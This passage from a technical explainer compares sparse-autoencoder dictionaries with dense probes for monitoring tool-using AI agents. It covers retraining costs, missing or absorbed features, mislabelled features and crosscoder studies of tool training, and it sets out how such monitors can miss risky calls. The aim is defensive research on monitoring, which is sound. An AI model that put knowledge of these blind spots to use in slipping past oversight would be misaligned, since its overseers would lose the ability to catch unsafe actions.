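In the comments on the DeepMind post, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks objects that these experiments test the wrong thing. Even with a perfect SAE, he wouldn't necessarily expect a probe restricted to a few features to generalise much better than a dense one. He thinks a fairer test would let people choose which features the classifier may use, based on their understanding of those features. That could help when a misleading cue always occurs with the intended concept in the available data, so that labels alone can't separate the two.

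Adding a credentials feature to a monitor for `rotate_api_key`, as described earlier, is an example of this. None of the comparisons between dense and SAE probes tests it on tools, since Tatsat and Shater selected their features statistically. In the closest experiment, Kantamneni and colleagues used o1 instead of a person to try to drop irrelevant features, which brought only small gains.

Another commenter doubts that the situation Marks describes comes up often, because a team willing to work on interpreting features could instead work on collecting better data. Better data is often feasible to collect for tools, since a developer can make a cue like the `delete_` names unreliable by renaming some of them. It is harder when the missing examples are real attacks or expensive mistakes.

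## When the sparse autoencoder itself must be retrained

Choosing features by hand works only if the dictionary contains suitable ones. The case for SAEs assumes that a developer trains this dictionary once and then reuses it. In practice, each model and each layer needs its own dictionary, trained on data varied enough to cover what the agents will do. An SAE still runs when an agent gets a new tool, because the encoder accepts any activation of the right length, but its features may describe the new activations poorly.

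### One dictionary for each layer

The Qwen team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a public collection of SAEs, gives an idea of how many SAEs this can take. The team trained two versions of an SAE on every layer of seven Qwen models. The models have between 24 and 64 layers, so the total is 544 SAEs, each for "a specific layer of a specific model".

Most developers need only a few sparse autoencoders, one for each layer their monitors read. Tatsat and Shater's SAE probes, for example, use six for GPT-OSS-20B.

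### Ready-made and custom dictionaries

To load a ready-made SAE in Hapke and Cardozo's toolkit, a developer gives a model name and a layer number. Hapke and Cardozo recommend layer 20 for Nemotron. The developer doesn't specify the agent's tools, which fits the claim that one SAE serves every agent.

They suggest a custom SAE for a developer's own agent, even if the agent runs on a supported model. This SAE is trained on activations from prompts containing that agent's system prompt and tool descriptions, so its dictionary depends on one toolset, much as a dense probe does.

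The two options are compatible, since a ready-made dictionary may be good enough for many agents. But Hapke and Cardozo don't say how a developer would know when it isn't. A developer could run both dictionaries on the same logged steps and compare how well their features predict the agent's choice of tool.

A custom dictionary may also be trained on little data. The project's half a million pairs would give about a million activations, one per request. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) report in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that SAEs are usually trained on hundreds of millions to billions of activations. To test whether SAEs need that many, they trained several types on 5, 25, 50 and 500 million activations from web text.

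Small training sets were enough for many purposes. SAEs trained on 5 million activations rebuilt their inputs nearly as well as those trained on 500 million, and their best single feature for a given concept usually predicted it about as well. But the features were mostly different. On Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of the features in the 5-million SAE closely matched a feature in the 500-million SAE, compared with 29% for the 50-million SAE. The amount of data may not explain all of this difference. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs trained on identical data from different random starting points also learned substantially different features.

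A developer who retrains a dictionary should therefore expect a new set of features rather than an improved version of the old one. If feature 1,204 stood for credentials before, it may now stand for something unrelated. Every classifier built on the old features needs new weights, and someone has to check or rewrite the feature descriptions. The developer can reuse the labelled examples by running them through the new SAE. If five agents share one dictionary, retraining it disrupts all five monitors, while retraining a dense probe affects only its own agent.

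### How a dictionary can fall short on a new tool

The simplest problem is that the SAE's dictionary has no feature for a concept the agent's tools involve. Suppose a developer adds a tool called `revoke_certificate`, but security certificates rarely appeared in the SAE's training text. A feature for them would have reduced the total reconstruction error very little, so training was unlikely to produce one.

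Researchers can count the features an SAE misses in artificial data, where every feature is known, but not in a real model, because there is no complete list of the concepts it represents. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes an experiment with 128 known features, each active in about 9% of examples. The training method takes a range of expected frequencies as a setting. The SAE recovered all 128 features when that range included 9%, but only five (3.9%) when it stopped at 1%. The experiment shows that an SAE can miss nearly every feature if its design assumes the wrong frequencies, but not how often SAEs miss rare ideas in real text.

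In other cases, the dictionary represents the concept but splits it among several features, partly because SAEs are trained to keep few features active. Suppose deletion adds (1, 0) to an activation and accounts add (0, 1), so a request to delete an account gives (1, 1). The SAE can rebuild this with two active features, one for deletion and one for accounts, or with a single feature for deleting accounts that points along (1, 1). If it learns the single feature, the general deletion feature can stay at zero for exactly the requests a risk monitor most needs to catch. Researchers call this *absorption*. More data does not reliably prevent it, since Ghosh and colleagues' small-budget SAEs often scored better on a test for absorption than the 500-million versions did.

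Features can also fail to activate on texts where they should, as the living-room feature did in French. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how common this is. For each feature, they collected texts that activate it and had a language model write ten similar ones. They call the share of those ten that also activate the feature its *sensitivity*.

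In a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 features were found that scored well on a standard test of interpretability. Of these, 82 (6%) were active on at most half of new texts similar to those that had activated them, and 23 on at most a fifth. Poorly matched texts don't explain these failures, because human judges rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from texts that did. They gave the same rating to 83% of additional texts that did activate the feature.

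Features were less sensitive in larger dictionaries, averaging 0.92 to 0.94 in those with 65,000 features but 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. A million-feature dictionary may be more likely to have a feature for certificates, but its average feature fails to activate on about one similar text in seven. These averages may overstate sensitivity for unusual tools, because Tian and colleagues excluded features with fewer than 15 activating examples in 2 million tokens of text.

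Finally, the feature may work but have the wrong label. Parkhamchuk and Payne tested automatic descriptions and also asked interpretability researchers to write descriptions by hand, using test prompts and steering. The researchers' descriptions scored 58%, compared with 84% for Delphi's and 82% for the agent's. Parkhamchuk and Payne take this as weak evidence that something other than the labelling method limits the scores. If some features have no short, accurate description, better labelling won't help an auditor who has to rely on those features.

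In early tests, Tian and colleagues found that adding a feature's automatic description to the language model's instructions made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. They believe the descriptions were sometimes too general. A feature that activates only for passwords might be labeled "security operations", and a developer who relied on that label would wrongly assume that the monitor covered `revoke_certificate`.

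### When the model is trained further

Many public SAEs are trained on base models rather than the tuned models that developers use in agents. Six of the seven models in *Qwen-Scope* are base models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) provides new SAEs for instruction-tuned Qwen3 models because these are closer to what people deploy.

The usual test of a base SAE on a tuned model replaces each activation with the SAE's reconstruction and measures how much worse the model predicts the next token. Base SAEs do well on this test. In *Gemma Scope* (2024), Google's release of SAEs for Gemma 2, base SAEs harmed the tuned 9B model's predictions only slightly more than SAEs trained on the tuned model did. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports an added loss on ordinary web text of 0.886 for the tuned Gemma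 2 2B and 0.863 for its base version.

The rebuilt activations were less accurate than these losses suggest. *Gemma Scope* suggests this may be because tuning mainly changes how strongly the model uses its old features, and adds some new chat features that have little effect on next-token prediction. For tool use, a small average effect could hide a large error at an important token. Suppose a faulty reconstruction adds 2 to the loss at the one token where the model commits to a call, which makes the correct token about seven times less likely. Averaged over 1,000 tokens, the loss rises by only 0.002.

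A test on a single concept found a clearer difference. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares base SAEs for Gemma with versions trained further on chat conversations. Their prediction losses were similar, but they differed in how well they reconstructed the direction for refusing a request. The base version's output had a cosine similarity of 0.86 to the original direction, and the chat version's had 0.98. The base SAE kept most of the direction, but a monitor that relied on refusal would lose some of its signal.

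Researchers do reuse dictionaries trained on base models. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the base version of GPT-4o, then applied it to chat conversations in several further-trained versions. But none of these tests included tool calls. Shi and colleagues' reconstruction error rose sharply when they switched from web text to tool prompts on the same model, so a change in the type of text can increase the error even without further training.

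### Features that appear with tool training

The best evidence on how tool training changes a model's features comes from a *crosscoder*, an SAE that rebuilds two models' activations for the same text from one list of features. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) trained 48 crosscoders on the base version of Qwen2.5-3B and a version trained with reinforcement learning to write tool calls. In 36 of them, they reserved 3 to 10% of the features for each model and let both models share the rest.

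Strengthening one of the features reserved for the tool-trained model raised its tool score by 65 percentage points (95% interval 48 to 82). This was the best of many settings, measured on 40 prompts, and the researchers haven't repeated it on new ones. The score also counts a call as correct if it names any tool on the list, even if that tool doesn't suit the request. In their published example, the model first asks the user to clarify a vague request. With the feature strengthened, it invents a request about splitting a list and calls a tool for it. This improves the score, but a tool-need monitor should flag the call as unnecessary. The feature evidently makes the model more likely to write calls, which is different from detecting when a call is needed.

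Tool use was spread over many shared features as well as the reserved ones. Strengthening a single shared feature raised the score by up to 32.5 points, and strengthening 38 of them raised it by 62.5. A developer who picked only the strongest shared feature would have captured about half the effect.

Passing the base model's activations through the crosscoders also raised the model's score from 0% to an average of 6.8%, though the model never wrote a call in the correct format. Shportko and colleagues conclude that the shared features partly represent which tool to use, while the exact format depends on features specific to the tool-trained model. If so, a dictionary trained on the base model might still capture which tool to use after tool training but miss the features for writing a call. They didn't test this directly, because the crosscoders were trained on both models from the start.

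The design also partly determines which features count as old or new. A reserved feature can't contribute to the base model's activations, even if the base model represents the same idea. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) describes how, in crosscoders without reserved features, the sparsity penalty can also make a feature look exclusive to the tuned model when the base model uses it too.

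The tool-trained model's score rose from 19% to 50% on average when the researchers replaced its activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions. They suggest that the crosscoder removes irrelevant noise. But a faithful reconstruction would have left the model's behaviour unchanged, so these dictionaries distort the activations in a way that affects tool calls.

The labels are no more reliable here than elsewhere. The researchers had a language model describe ten of the top reserved features, then tested whether each description could distinguish texts that strongly activate the feature from random texts. Only four descriptions reached the researchers' own standard of 0.8, and three scored 0.50 to 0.55, where guessing would score 0.5. One of those three features still separated tool prompts from general text with an AUROC of 0.954, so it was useful as a detector even though its description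 was not informative. Many of the features respond to formatting, such as the marker that opens a tool call, so a change of chat template could stop them from activating.

These results all come from one small model and one method of tool training. They also varied by layer, and the researchers found no suitable reserved feature at two of the nine layers they examined.

### What a dictionary costs

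Shi and colleagues needed four GPU-hours to train their Qwen3.5-4B dictionary on about 60 million tokens. That is about 67,000 times as many examples as the 900 tasks Sun and colleagues used for their probe. If GPU time grows in proportion to the data, Ghosh and colleagues' 500 million activations would take about 33 GPU-hours on a model of that size. Saving that many activations, at 4,096 two-byte numbers each, would require about 4 terabytes, although Ghosh and colleagues avoided this by generating activations as they were needed.

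Retraining the autoencoder is still affordable for a small model. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, 33 GPU-hours cost about $100. By comparison, labeling 900 examples for a probe takes a person 15 hours at one minute per example.

Retraining a sparse autoencoder takes more compute for larger models, because collecting the training activations requires running the model. Hapke and Cardozo ran their experiments on four NVIDIA B200 GPUs, though they say smaller experiments can use less. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* treats collecting activations from a trillion-parameter model as an engineering project in its own right.

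Updating an existing sparse autoencoder (SAE) may take less compute than training a new one. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) changed the training objective for only the last 25 million tokens, a few percent of a typical budget, so that the SAE would preserve the model's predictions as well as its activations. This removed 20 to 50% of the extra prediction loss the SAE caused. The result suggests that a short update can improve an SAE, but Karvonen tested it on ordinary SAE training, not on new tools or newly tuned models, so it doesn't show that such an update works for agents.

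Whether a dictionary pays for itself depends on how much labelling it saves. Suppose it costs D to train and serves n classifiers, each of which would cost L₁ to label as a dense probe and L₂ as an SAE probe. The dictionary pays for itself when

n(L₁ − L₂) > D

If an SAE probe needs 100 fewer labels at $0.50 each, it saves $50 per classifier, so a $100 dictionary pays for itself after two classifiers. If it needs as many labels as a dense probe, L₁ − L₂ is zero and no number of classifiers will recover the dictionary's cost. Kantamneni and colleagues found that adding SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement even when training examples were scarce, which suggests the second case. A free ready-made dictionary brings D close to zero but doesn't reduce the number of labels needed.

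Other uses can justify training a dictionary. The Qwen team used theirs to find and suppress a feature that made a model slip into Chinese, to compare what different benchmarks test, to classify toxic text in several languages and to generate safety training data. A dense probe detects only what its labels define, so it can't replace a dictionary for work like this.

Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly recommend starting with a well-tuned supervised probe when the target is known in advance. They find an SAE more compelling for discovering something new or comparing a model across many questions. A developer who wants an alarm for unnecessary tool calls already knows the target, so a probe fits that case. An SAE may be more useful to a team trying to find out why several agents keep choosing the wrong tool, since the team may not yet know what to look for.
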